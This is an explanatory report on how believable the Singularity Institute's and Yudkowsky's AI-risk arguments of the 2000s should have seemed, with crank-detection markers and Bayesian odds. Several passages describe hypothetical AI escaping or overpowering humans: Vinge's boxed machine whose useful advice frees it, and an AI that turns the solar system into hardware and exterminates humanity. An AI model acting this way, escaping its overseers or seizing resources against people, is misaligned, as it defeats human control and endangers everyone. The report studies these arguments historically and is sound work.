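# How credible early AI risk arguments should have seemed to a careful observer in the 2000s

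## What did people warning about AI in the 2000s claim?

Between 2000 and 2009 a small American non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that people might build machines smarter than themselves within the century, and that such machines might wipe humanity out. Its writers and their sympathisers developed the argument on a few online forums. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and its concerns have since spread well beyond the mailing lists where they began. How much belief they deserved in the 2000s depends on what the writers said at the time and how much of it an outsider could check.

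### The idea and the people who held it

The core idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that human survival depended on building it early, but he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

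Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the term "the Singularity." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected runaway progress to follow and named human extinction as one possible result. He thought locking the machine up would not help, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would eventually give them useful advice that happened to set it free. Vinge also explained how he might be wrong. If single neurons computed far more than most people assumed, the computers of 1993 could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and the Singularity might never come.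 He also cited the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years.

By then the discussion had moved to email. The Extropians list, which began in 1991, gathered transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Its writers included Robin Hanson, who became an economist at George Mason University, Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later held posts at Yale and Oxford, and a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky. By March 1999, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky had his own list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. The SL4 list, short for "Shock Level Four", followed in February 2000, and its members discussed superintelligence and threats to human existence.

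In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked for a non-profit to pay for the work. He posted the paper on 1 January 2000 to the Extropians list, his own Singularitarian list and another list for transhumanists. On 27 July 2000 he founded a non-profit with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. For its first years the institute did little more than support Yudkowsky's own research. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the board of advisers. The first Singularity Summit, a public conference, took place at Stanford in May 2006. That November Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily. In February 2009 he used those posts to seed a new group site, LessWrong, and the institute said that year that it recruited through the site.

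Yudkowsky was twenty when he co-founded the institute. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan noted that he never attended college and thought his writing had the arrogance of the self-taught, though he also found him fresh and funny. Hanson and Bostrom held doctorates and university posts, but neither worked for the institute. The early texts were also not meant to persuade strangers. Yudkowsky warned readers of his plan that he assumed they already knew what a Singularity was and why it was desirable, and he most wanted to reach programmers and rich sympathisers in Silicon Valley.

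### The state of AI at the time

The AI of the day bore little resemblance to what these texts described. The programs that worked each did one thing. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, could only play chess. The field had promised too much since its founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956, and many researchers had learned to avoid talk of human-level machines. Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units loosely modelled on brain cells, had fallen out of favour, and many specialists in machine learning preferred methods with tidier mathematics. Good had guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but in 2001 that looked like an old idea that had not worked out.

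The institute's own people did not dispute AI's disappointing record. Yudkowsky described the replacement of human experts as the great failed promise of AI, a "shiny sparkly minefield". His best example of an existing AI was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat had written some twenty years earlier that had produced novel results in a game and in chip design. A decade later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) conceded that researchers had repeatedly found the problem harder than they expected, and said they were not highly confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades.

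The warnings had to rest on forecasts rather than on what machines were doing at the time. Vinge relied largely on the steady growth of computing power. Bostrom used estimates of the brain's processing power to project when computers would match it. Yudkowsky expected the decisive advances to come from original work on software, which is harder to forecast than hardware growth and harder for an outsider to assess.

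### From building the machine to warning about it

The institute began with a plan to build AI, not to warn about it. In that plan, from January 2000, Yudkowsky thought the technology most likely to exterminate the human race was nanotechnology, the manufacture of devices at the scale of molecules. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He proposed to do this by building a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use the improved intelligence to redesign itself again. His target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. He also expected hostility from the public and wanted to be ready to evade regulation of AI if opposing it failed.

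Yudkowsky later explained why he had seen no risk in this. In the essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the site Read the Sequences, he wrote that his younger self had argued that a superintelligence would be moral, which would make delay the only danger.

By mid-2001 he had partly given this up. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length document dated 15 June, discussed how to build what the institute called a Friendly AI, one with goals that are reliably good for people. He told designers not to count on the AI being dim, deceived or locked up, because such safeguards would fail in the long term, and he said the future of humanity was at stake. But the institute still aimed to create the first transhuman AI itself. Yudkowsky gave this as its long-term purpose that spring in the notice of its charitable status, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity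 Institute receives tax-exempt status*, where he also said that it was starting to press Friendly AI on other projects.

Yudkowsky (2008) did not describe the sharper break until 30 September 2008, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that in late 2002 he worked out what his 1997 proposals would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, and concluded that they would have killed everyone. By his account, he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI by 2001 but had not stopped, because he had not felt that failure was a real possibility. His new rule was to go no further until he positively knew it was safe. His recollection six years later is weak evidence for the date, but it is consistent with the 2003 cancellation of Flare, a programming language that the institute had been developing for its AI work.

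The public wording lagged well behind. A blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), copied the institute's description of itself that April as a non-profit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Timelines records that the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI from 2000 until 2006. In August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) opened a draft chapter on AI for a scholarly book on global catastrophes by saying that AI's greatest danger was that people conclude too early that they understand it. From 2007, the tax forms referred to "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and to building a community of researchers. They did not mention improving humanity's chance of survival until 2010.

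An old copy of the Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the change to 2005, but none of these texts supports that date. They show the change happening in stages. The danger was acknowledged in print in June 2001, Yudkowsky privately suspended plans to build in late 2002, and the official language was revised from 2007. The aim was still to build a superhuman AI, but a proof of safety now had to come first. The AI researcher Shane Legg understood the position that way in a comment on the 2008 post. He doubted the strategy because he thought somebody else would probably build a powerful AI while the institute was still working on the proof.

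### Four claims

The warnings bundled together at least four claims, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The possibility claim is that machines will surpass people at most intellectual work, plausibly this century. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a stronger claim, arguing for expecting "superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the next century". He was then a doctoral student in London, and he added postscripts to the paper until 2008.

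The speed claim was that one project's AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it in weeks or less, which was informally called "foom". In June 2001 Yudkowsky wrote only that it was possible for AIs to improve far past the human level, and to do so "very quickly by the standards of human timescales", without giving a number. Vinge had been bolder in 1993, when he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the event. Yudkowsky defended the rapid, single-project version at length against Hanson in a debate on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008.

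The goals claim is that such a machine would by default pursue goals incompatible with human survival. The claim depends mostly on the words "by default", which scarcely appear in the early texts. In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed a sceptic's story in which an AI, asked to solve a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He replied hopefully that if designers could build an AI that fully understood what people mean by friendly behaviour, they might not have to compromise at all. By September 2008 he was trying to make other AI designers see "the smallness of the target in the search space", meaning that very few of the machines one could build would leave people alive. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues explained the reason more soberly. People need scarce resources to survive, and an AI with other aims may have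 other uses for those resources, so it could be lethal without malice.

The last is the institute claim, that the Singularity Institute was equipped to solve this problem or to build the first safe system. Nobody at the institute put it in quite those words, but in April 2001, when it had only a few people, it announced that it intended "to directly implement the Singularity", which implied that it could. It later claimed less. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he was not ready to write code, and in 2010 the institute said it was too small to do all the research needed. Even so, in 2011 it said that its research and outreach had "set the agenda" for the whole subject.

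A reader could accept any of these claims and still reject the next. Good believed that machine intelligence was possible and would lead to an intelligence explosion, yet he urged people to build it quickly. In 2000, Yudkowsky accepted the claims about possibility and speed but rejected the one about goals. Hanson took machine intelligence seriously enough to write economics papers about it, but expected slower and more gradual change. One hostile commenter on the 2008 post granted that the idea of human-level AI was not mad, and ridiculed only the notion that Yudkowsky's group would get there by sitting and thinking.

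It is consistent to accept some of these claims and reject others, although the speed claim presupposes the possibility claim. The goals claim is about what such a machine would do if somebody built one, so it could be true even if nobody does for three hundred years, or if improvement takes decades. Slow improvement would, however, leave time to notice a mistake and correct it. The institute claim could be false while the other three were true, which would be the worst case. Anyone who believed all four claims had to be at least as confident in each one as in all four together.

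Outsiders often missed these distinctions. Horgan recalled that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose best-selling books presented the Singularity mainly as good news.

### The careful observer and three dates

The careful observer in this report is an educated non-specialist in the 2000s who reads the public texts, has time to check them and knows nothing of later events. Such a reader can follow an argument, look up a reference and notice when a text contradicts an earlier one. However, the observer had to take Yudkowsky's best example, Eurisko, largely on trust because, as he pointed out, nobody could get hold of its source code. The observer also could not take account of people's changes of mind unless they announced them.

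The available writing changed a great deal over the decade, so a judgment of the arguments has to specify a date. At the end of 2001, an observer could read Good, whose forecast had just expired, as well as Vinge, Bostrom, the plan of 2000, and *Creating Friendly AI*. There was also an institute, then seventeen months old, that wanted to build a superhuman machine.

By the end of 2005, Yudkowsky's work also included a 2004 paper, now known as *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, on what goals a Friendly AI should have. Flare had been abandoned, but the institute's stated purpose was still to create a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky did not explain why he had stopped until 2008.

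The record is by far the richest at the end of 2009. By then it included the posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, and his two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). In December 2009, the third edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited him on Friendly AI. The field's professional association, the AAAI, had by then held a panel on the long-term future of AI.

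An observer in the 2000s could not have read papers from 2010 to 2012, so those papers are not part of the evidence the observer had to weigh. They do help clarify loosely worded claims that the same people had made a year or two earlier.

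## How can an observer tell a crank from an early dissenter?

Checking the Singularity Institute's arguments properly could have taken a careful observer weeks. It was quicker to ask first whether the author was a crank, meaning someone who clings to a worthless theory whatever anyone says against it. But people who are right before everyone else can look much the same. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren faced ridicule for proposing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and in 2005 they won a Nobel Prize for it. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Price (2022) cites them as mavericks who were proved right, but concedes that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing.

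### Gardner's crank and Baez's index

The best-known guide to telling cranks from dissenters was Martin Gardner's *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science* (1952), which he expanded from a 1950 magazine article on the "hermit scientist". Its first chapter, excerpted in the blog post *Gardner on Pseudo-scientists* (2010), describes two main traits of the crank. The more important is isolation. The crank has no useful contact with people who work in the field, so he lectures to societies he founded and writes for journals he may also edit. The other is a tendency to paranoia, which Gardner thought showed in five ways. The crank thinks he is a genius, regards his colleagues as blockheads, believes they are persecuting him, attacks the biggest names and best-established theories, and often writes in jargon he invented.

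Some signs of a crank also fit honest dissenters. Gardner quotes a flat-earther, Charles Silvester de Ford, who wrote in 1931 that he would rather stand alone and be right than follow the crowd into error. Marshall and Warren could have said the same. Gardner argued that the ordinary channels of science usually separate cranks from honest dissenters. He pointed out that physicists resisted relativity at first but never took Einstein for a crackpot.

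John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, turned a similar portrait into a scoring system, *The Crackpot Index*. A reprint, *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*, attributes his ability to spot crackpots to his long service moderating an online physics discussion group. The 37-item list starts everyone at −5 and adds points for faults. A false statement adds 1 point, and sticking to it after careful correction adds 5. Treating science fiction as fact adds 20, and comparing yourself to Galileo adds 40. The heaviest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory but "giving no concrete testable predictions". Baez meant the index partly as a joke, and the weights are his opinion.

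The index grew longer over time, so the version an observer saw depended on the date. NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993) had 16 items. The 37-item version was online by August 2007, when *The Friday Fillip* (2007), a column on the Canadian law blog Slaw, mentioned it.

People who discussed superintelligence had also seen the index. On 13 February 1998 a member of the Extropians list forwarded it, remarking that "several of its provisions could be taken to heart on this list". That copy, archived as *Crackpot Index* (1998), had 18 items and a top penalty of 40 points, again for making no testable predictions. In February 2002 Eugen Leitl sent the same list Michael Shermer's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002), a magazine column that sets out Gardner's signs. Neither message shows that anyone wrote differently afterwards. If anything, this exposure makes the signs slightly less useful, because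 an author who has read the checklist can avoid comparing himself to Galileo without having a better theory.

### Four markers

A crank marker is a visible feature of a text or author that is more common among cranks than among sound dissenters. A sound dissenter breaks with expert opinion for reasons that stand up to examination, even if the claim later turns out to be false. Gardner and Baez together list dozens of markers, many of which concern Einstein or personal oddity. Four of the markers carry over reasonably well to warnings about AI.

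An author is grandiose if he claims far more importance or ability than he has shown. Writing about a large subject is not grandiose in itself, so an astronomer can warn that an asteroid could end civilization without making any grand claim about herself. An author looks more like a crank if he calls himself a genius, expects a Nobel Prize or presents himself as the only person who can save the situation. He looks less like one if he credits earlier writers, admits what he cannot do and explains how he might be wrong.

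Confidence is harder to judge. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argued that great certainty before any test can be reasonable. Einstein must already have had a lot of evidence to pick the right equations for general relativity out of the vast number of possible ones, and it would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to notice the theory but too little to be sure of it. But this argument depends on his equations being right, so an observer who does not yet know whether a theory is right cannot use it, and a crank could defend himself the same way.

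A prediction is testable if it specifies what people will or will not observe, clearly enough and soon enough that readers could find out it was wrong. An author looks more like a crank if he makes no testable predictions, if his predictions would fit any outcome, or if he keeps moving his dates without comment. He looks less like one if he makes specific, dated claims and admits when they fail. A failed prediction is still evidence against the claim, but an author who made a testable prediction and admitted it failed looks less like a crank than one who never made any.

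A mechanism is an account of how the predicted result would come about, in steps that a reader can examine one at a time. Baez's crackpot index assigns 20 points for praising a theory at length without ever explaining it, and 10 for each new term that is not properly defined. A coined term can easily stand in for a missing step. The best sign is an author who points out his weakest step. It also helps if the steps rest on facts that readers can confirm elsewhere, because neatness proves little. Gardner warned that the parts of a clever crank's world usually "fit together beautifully, like a jig-saw puzzle".

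The last marker is whether the author deals in public with the best objections and sometimes changes his mind because of them. Insulting critics, repeating a refuted point and blaming a conspiracy for rejections all count against him. But a crank can also have an answer to everything. Gardner retells George Bernard Shaw's account of a meeting at which a flat-earth speaker silenced everyone who objected, because he had heard their arguments hundreds of times. Leiter Reports' *On “Cranks”* (2010) reprints Gardner's remark that some cranks are brilliant and well educated, with an excellent grasp of the science they are speculating about. Concessions are therefore better evidence than clever replies, especially when the author gives up something he wanted to keep.

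### What a marker does to the odds

An observer who spots a marker still has to decide how much it should matter. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before the observer considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

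Suppose, for simplicity, that an author is either a sound dissenter or a crank, and that 40% of sound dissenters are grandiose, compared with 80% of cranks. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or one half, so finding that the author is grandiose halves the odds that he is sound. If the observer began with odds of 1 to 4, they fall to 1 to 8, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 11%.

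On the same figures, modesty is stronger evidence than boasting. Sixty percent of sound dissenters are not grandiose, against 20% of cranks, so modesty is three times as common among sound dissenters. If an author could have boasted but did not, the odds that the author is a sound dissenter rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. Modesty is the stronger evidence because, on these assumptions, it is rare among cranks and boasting is common even among sound dissenters.

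The result depends heavily on the starting odds. Price admits that most fringe proposals fail, which is a reason to start low. If an author's odds start at 1 to 99, evidence of modesty raises them only to 3 to 99, or about 3%. A full calculation would also need starting odds for each of the four claims and a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence.

### Has anyone tested the markers?

No published study appears to have measured how often observers can tell cranks from early dissenters. The obvious way to do this would be to collect the early writings of past cranks and dissenters, have people score them without knowing how things turned out, and count how often the scores put each writer in the right group.

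An early attempt to identify cranks was *A Measure for Crackpots* (Gruenberger, 1962), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Gruenberger drew up a checklist of 13 items, including predictability, humility, open-mindedness and paranoia. He applied it to recognized scientists, discredited crackpots and advocates of extrasensory perception, whose standing he regarded as still open to debate. He showed that the difference between known scientists and known crackpots can be expressed in numbers, but not that the numbers would correctly sort people whose standing was still unknown.

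The nearest thing to a measurement came half a century later, when Kelk and Devine (2012) compared 20 physics papers from arXiv with 20 from viXra. ArXiv is the main online repository for physics, and scientists who could not get their work onto it set up viXra in 2009. All of the arXiv papers had authors at a university or something equivalent, compared with 35% of the viXra papers. Journals had published 65% of the arXiv papers and 15% of the viXra papers. Ninety percent of the viXra papers had a single author, compared with 35% of the arXiv papers. Equations were almost no help in distinguishing the groups, since both had about the same number per paper. Kelk and Devine called many of their indicators weak because they appeared in a third of the papers or fewer.

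Kelk and Devine's study is weak evidence that an observer can identify cranks. It covered only 40 papers, and arXiv scrutinizes work from recognized institutions less, so affiliation partly determines which papers appear there. They did not check whether any of the papers was correct, and they did not count signs of grandiosity or engagement with critics.

ArXiv's own software is more impressive, at least at detecting outsiders. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, interviewed the site's founder, Paul Ginsparg, who had written a program that sorted papers into subjects by their technical vocabulary. Ginsparg noticed that the papers it could not place tended to be fringe work. Another program, which looked only at very common words, also picked out unusual papers. Ginsparg called the result "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering". By his account, though, it detects training, because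 people who read and write in a field absorb its way of writing. Outsiders do not, and neither does somebody who combines two unrelated fields, as a person writing about AI, economics and human extinction in 2001 more or less had to do.

The software also learns partly from the decisions of arXiv's volunteer moderators, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence that they are right. Reyes-Galindo describes a disputed paper by a researcher at a well-regarded institution, which moderators had moved to a category physicists treat as a dustbin. A scientist who favoured the same unusual techniques read it and did not think the author was a crank, though he said one of the diagrams was the kind that makes physicists think "crackpot!"

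### Where the markers mislead

Gardner and Baez were mostly writing about subjects in which a wrong theory is soon exposed. Baez's index is explicitly for physics, where a new theory can be checked against established theory and often by experiment. Gardner began with astronomy and set the social sciences aside as a separate subject. A forecast about machines that might exist in 2040 is harder to check. Price points out that catastrophic risks from new technology are likely to be novel and rare, so data will be scarce and people will have to speculate. A sound forecaster and a crank may then both fail to offer a test that could be run within a few years. If 90% of cranks and 80% of sound forecasters fail in this way, the likelihood ratio is about 0.9, and the marker that Baez penalised most heavily barely changes the odds that a forecaster is sound. An observer could still ask for smaller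 predictions along the way, but could not expect anything like a laboratory result.

The markers also overlap. Someone who thinks he is a genius is more likely to think his critics are fools, so an observer who has seen the boasting should be less surprised by the insults. Gardner himself treated his five habits as expressions of a single tendency. Suppose all four markers count against an author, and each one alone would halve his odds. If the markers were independent, together they would reduce odds of 1 to 4 to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. If all four came from the same arrogant temperament, the odds should fall only to about 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. Baez's index has this problem too, because it penalizes an author three times for comparing himself to Einstein, Newton and Galileo, which may be one fault.

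The most serious limit of these markers is that they measure the author more than the claim. Price describes disagreeing with a physicist friend in 2011 about two improbable reports. A team of respected scientists had announced neutrinos travelling faster than light, and Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer with a chequered past, said he had a working cold fusion reactor. The friend found the neutrinos more believable because of who had done the work, but a loose optical lead turned out to have caused the result. Price had thought Rossi's claim less improbable on the physics. Mainstream physics has not accepted the reactor either, so ignoring reputation did no better.

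Doubts about an author can lower a claim's probability proportionally less than they lower the odds that the author is sound. Suppose that 20% of the startling claims made by sound dissenters are true, and 2% of those made by cranks. If the observer first gives the author a 20% chance of being sound, the claim is about 5.6% likely. If noticing the author's grandiosity halves the odds that the author is sound, that chance falls to 11% and the claim's probability falls to 4%. The claim loses less than a third of its probability because cranks are sometimes right. A 4% chance would still be a lot if the claim were that humanity might die out. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a warning of catastrophe is unusually harmful. This is a good reason to read further than one would for a new theory of gravity, though not a reason to think the warning true.

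An observer could assess the theory without assessing its author. *Science and Illusions* (2016) proposes judging a theory by how complex its assumptions are compared with those of the best existing theories. The method has been tried only briefly, on a few selected cases, and it was published too late for observers in the 2000s to use. It would not have helped much with AI anyway, since there was no accepted theory of machine intelligence for comparison.

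A marker should therefore matter more when a claim depends more on its author. The institute claim depends almost entirely on Yudkowsky because it is about what he and his colleagues were able to do, so grandiosity or a refusal to answer critics should count heavily there. The possibility claim hardly depends on him. Good and Vinge had argued for it before the institute existed, and Yudkowsky's manner could not make their reasons better or worse. The speed and goals claims fall in between. An observer could check parts of the reasoning, but few other people were making the detailed case, so the observer had to rely partly on the judgment of Yudkowsky and his colleagues.

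## How grandiose were the early writings?

Almost everything the Singularity Institute published before 2006 included, early on, a sentence about saving or losing the human race. Some of this was unavoidable, because even a modest author writing about a superhuman machine that might kill everyone has to mention everyone dying. But other sentences were about how good the author's and his colleagues' ideas were and how few people they needed, which the subject didn't require.

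Large stakes should count against almost none of the four claims. They follow from the goals claim, so an observer who finds that claim less credible because its consequences would be enormous is penalizing it for its content. Only a small reduction in credibility is fair, because people who want to feel important are probably drawn to enormous subjects.

Large claims of ability count most against the institute claim and hardly at all against the possibility claim, but they should also lower an observer's confidence in the speed claim somewhat. Someone who overrates what a few clever people can do with a new theory will easily believe that one small project could outpace the rest of the world. Overconfidence is less relevant to the goals claim, because a designer with a high opinion of himself would normally expect to get the machine's goals right, as Yudkowsky hoped to in 2001.

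### The plan and its revision

In the email *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky announced his plan to the Extropians list on January 1. The technological timeline in its table of contents ran from the first version of a programming language to "Transcendence", and later sections covered patents and the board of directors. He signed the plan "Navigator" and defined failure in it as any event that "sterilizes Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System". He called the document the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity and wrote that "it has no competition". That was probably true, since hardly anyone else was trying. In the same paragraph, he wrote that he did not guarantee perfection or claim any authority.

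The plan was more modest than its title about what Yudkowsky's own group could do. He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build, so he wanted unpaid programmers and eventually a whole industry to share the work. He expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. Even so, he thought a staff of that size could probably reach the Singularity if it had unlimited time.

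By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note to his plan saying that much of it was obsolete. The industry it called for might be unnecessary, and a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder. He credited the change to a better understanding of the problem, which he had set out in his own paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2*, and did not cite a working program. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reports in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical review of Yudkowsky's forecasts, that a later version of the paper was described as "the first serious attempt to design an AI" with the potential to become smarter than people. This is a fairly pure case of ability grandiosity, because in little over a year the job had shrunk from an industry to a team, and the evidence for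 the change was Yudkowsky's opinion of his own theory.

*Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, is harder to score. Yudkowsky opened it with two endorsements. Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. K. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, credited the institute with starting to fill one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. Both men moved in the same futurist circles as Yudkowsky, so their praise showed little more than that he was not isolated there.

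But Yudkowsky had circulated drafts before the launch and asked academics as well as futurists for comments. Several pages in, he admitted that he had still not said what friendly behaviour consists of. He also wanted the machine to be able to abandon his theory, something the cranks Gardner described do not usually allow for. He argued that if a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, a truly perfect Friendly AI would be smart enough to redesign itself along those lines.

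### "Earth needs Flare"

The plan had called for a new programming language named Flare, which the institute set out to create in 2001. Flare was to store programs and data as XML, a text format that programs use to exchange structured data. Programmers would be able to attach notes to any part of a program, and other programs could read and act on them. The institute hoped this would help an AI inspect and rewrite its own code.

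The foreword to the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) is titled "Earth needs Flare". Its author, probably Yudkowsky, who was in charge of the specifications, wrote that "Flare is really good" and contained concepts nobody had seen before. He expected to solve problems with it that no other programming language could realistically handle, and he ranked it as the next step after object orientation, the dominant style of programming at the time. He also described the institute's mission as building a true artificial intelligence, a program "far before its time".

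A reader who read past the foreword would have found reasons to discount it. The author compared Flare favourably with LISP, the language AI researchers had traditionally used, but said he had no experience with LISP. He also estimated that nine-tenths of self-improving AI, and perhaps 97%, was cognitive science and had very little to do with programming languages, which implied that the world did not need Flare very badly.

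Yudkowsky was much more cautious when writing to programmers on the Extropians list. In *PROJ: Flare* (July 2001), he called Flare a proposal, said the project had not started and described the documents as informal and quickly written. Samantha Atkins, another member, thought XML was a terrible foundation and wrote that she could "scarcely think of a more crippled way" to build something so sophisticated. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: PROJ: Flare* (2001), began its defense of XML with the limits of the alternatives, plain text and LISP. A week later, KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) reported that the project had launched under a project manager, Dmitriy Myshkin.

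Little came of Flare. The Flare Project page lists a team of five and describes only a "current proposed design". The fullest account of the project's end is in a copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute, which a blogger posted in November 2005 under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005). According to the article, the institute quietly shelved Flare within a year because its analysts had decided that inventing a language to tackle AI "reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". Wikipedia is a weak source, but the article is otherwise admiring, so its author had no obvious motive to invent an embarrassing reason.

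Timelines dates the cancellation to 2003, a year or so later. Whichever date is right, the recorded reason is ignorance, not danger, so Flare's end is poor support for Yudkowsky's account of a change of heart about safety in late 2002. It matters more for the grandiosity score that the institute, after saying that Earth needed Flare, seems to have conceded that wanting it was a beginner's mistake. An observer could have read that concession by the end of 2005.

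### The seed AI programmer

The institute made its largest claims about its own ability after Flare. In May 2004 its new executive director used the first issue of a supporters' newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, to announce an upcoming software project to build "the world's first artificial general intelligence", meaning a machine that can handle the full range of problems people can (Emerson 2004). He wrote that the institute had the most advanced theoretical framework available for a seed AI and that it was nearly complete. The development team had two confirmed members, one of whom was Yudkowsky.

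According to the same issue, the institute was looking for major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, which would pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. In March and April its two largest donors had given $8,200 between them. The institute's lack of money doesn't show that its theory was wrong, but an observer could reasonably ask what the two people had done to make a first place in the world likely. The only support in the newsletter was the theory itself.

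Emerson did include one serious restraint. He said the institute would not start any project that might endanger humanity until it had proof that the result would be good for everyone, and he admitted that much work remained on the theory of friendliness. This responsible policy should soften the observer's view of the institute's character. It does less to support the institute's claim of ability, because it assumes that the institute could produce such a proof.

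For anyone who wanted to join, Emerson linked to Yudkowsky's essay "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", which Garfinkel quotes at length. Yudkowsky wrote that better theory would let the project get by with fewer people, but that "those few people will have to be brilliant". He used his 2002 paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, to gauge candidates. He said that anyone able to learn his newer theory, which he described as considerably deeper than anything he had put online, should have had no trouble with the paper. But he also said he knew people who had understood the paper on the first try and still lacked the ability to work on an AI project.

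Asking for brilliant colleagues is not grandiose in itself, and a project that could kill everyone ought to be selective. But the author set the standard for candidates and based it on his own work. His evidence that he met it himself was a theory nobody outside could read. An observer can discount a bad published theory by finding the mistake in it, but has only the author's word for an unpublished one. The essay also hurt recruitment, as the institute later recognized.

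### A new tone, or new readers?

The texts of 2006 to 2009 are noticeably more sober. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft chapter is cautious, and in 2008 he admitted that he was not ready to write code. But he wrote the chapter for a scholarly book, and academic editors do not print phrases like "Earth needs". To find out whether the institute had changed or had only adopted a more formal tone, an observer would need to compare texts written for the same readers.

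The institute's writing to its supporters is the best test, because it exists from both periods. Five and a half years after the newsletter, Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, invited readers of LessWrong to join the institute's work, as fifteen of them had done in a house in Santa Clara the previous summer. She wrote that several talented people had stayed away because they doubted they were good enough, and told them, "that kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it". The post described stakes as high as those in the newsletter, and extended them to a reader's decision about whether to send an email.

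She now wanted people to do completely different work. The projects included popular articles and videos, and academic papers on questions such as how quickly AI might improve and how many of the goals it could easily acquire would be foreign to human values. Nobody was recruiting a team of two to build the first general AI. The following year, in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), the institute told the same readers that it was tackling "the world's most important task" and that it was not the only group doing so.

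The language about the stakes varied by audience and hardly changed for insiders. The claims of ability became more modest in writing for both supporters and scholars, but they did not disappear. Yudkowsky still planned to build a superhuman AI once he could prove it safe, and outsiders had begun to complain that the group thought itself more rational than everyone else.

### The disavowal and the confessions of 2008

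Yudkowsky has taken back his early boasts in two ways. According to Garfinkel, he has made a blanket statement disavowing his work from before 2003. Garfinkel does not date the statement, so it is unclear how early an observer could have seen it. Yudkowsky also published a series of posts about his own past errors on Overcoming Bias in 2008, including *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

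Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky admits to the wrong mistake in these posts. In his reading, Yudkowsky explains why he took so long to worry about dangerous AI, and criticizes his old plans to build AI mainly for ignoring how hard and how important it was to make it safe. He doesn't address his failed forecasts or his apparent habit of overrating his own insights into AI. Garfinkel acknowledges that he chose unflattering examples on purpose and relied on memory and a quick re-reading of the posts, and he put the chance that he would want to correct something in his article at about 50%.

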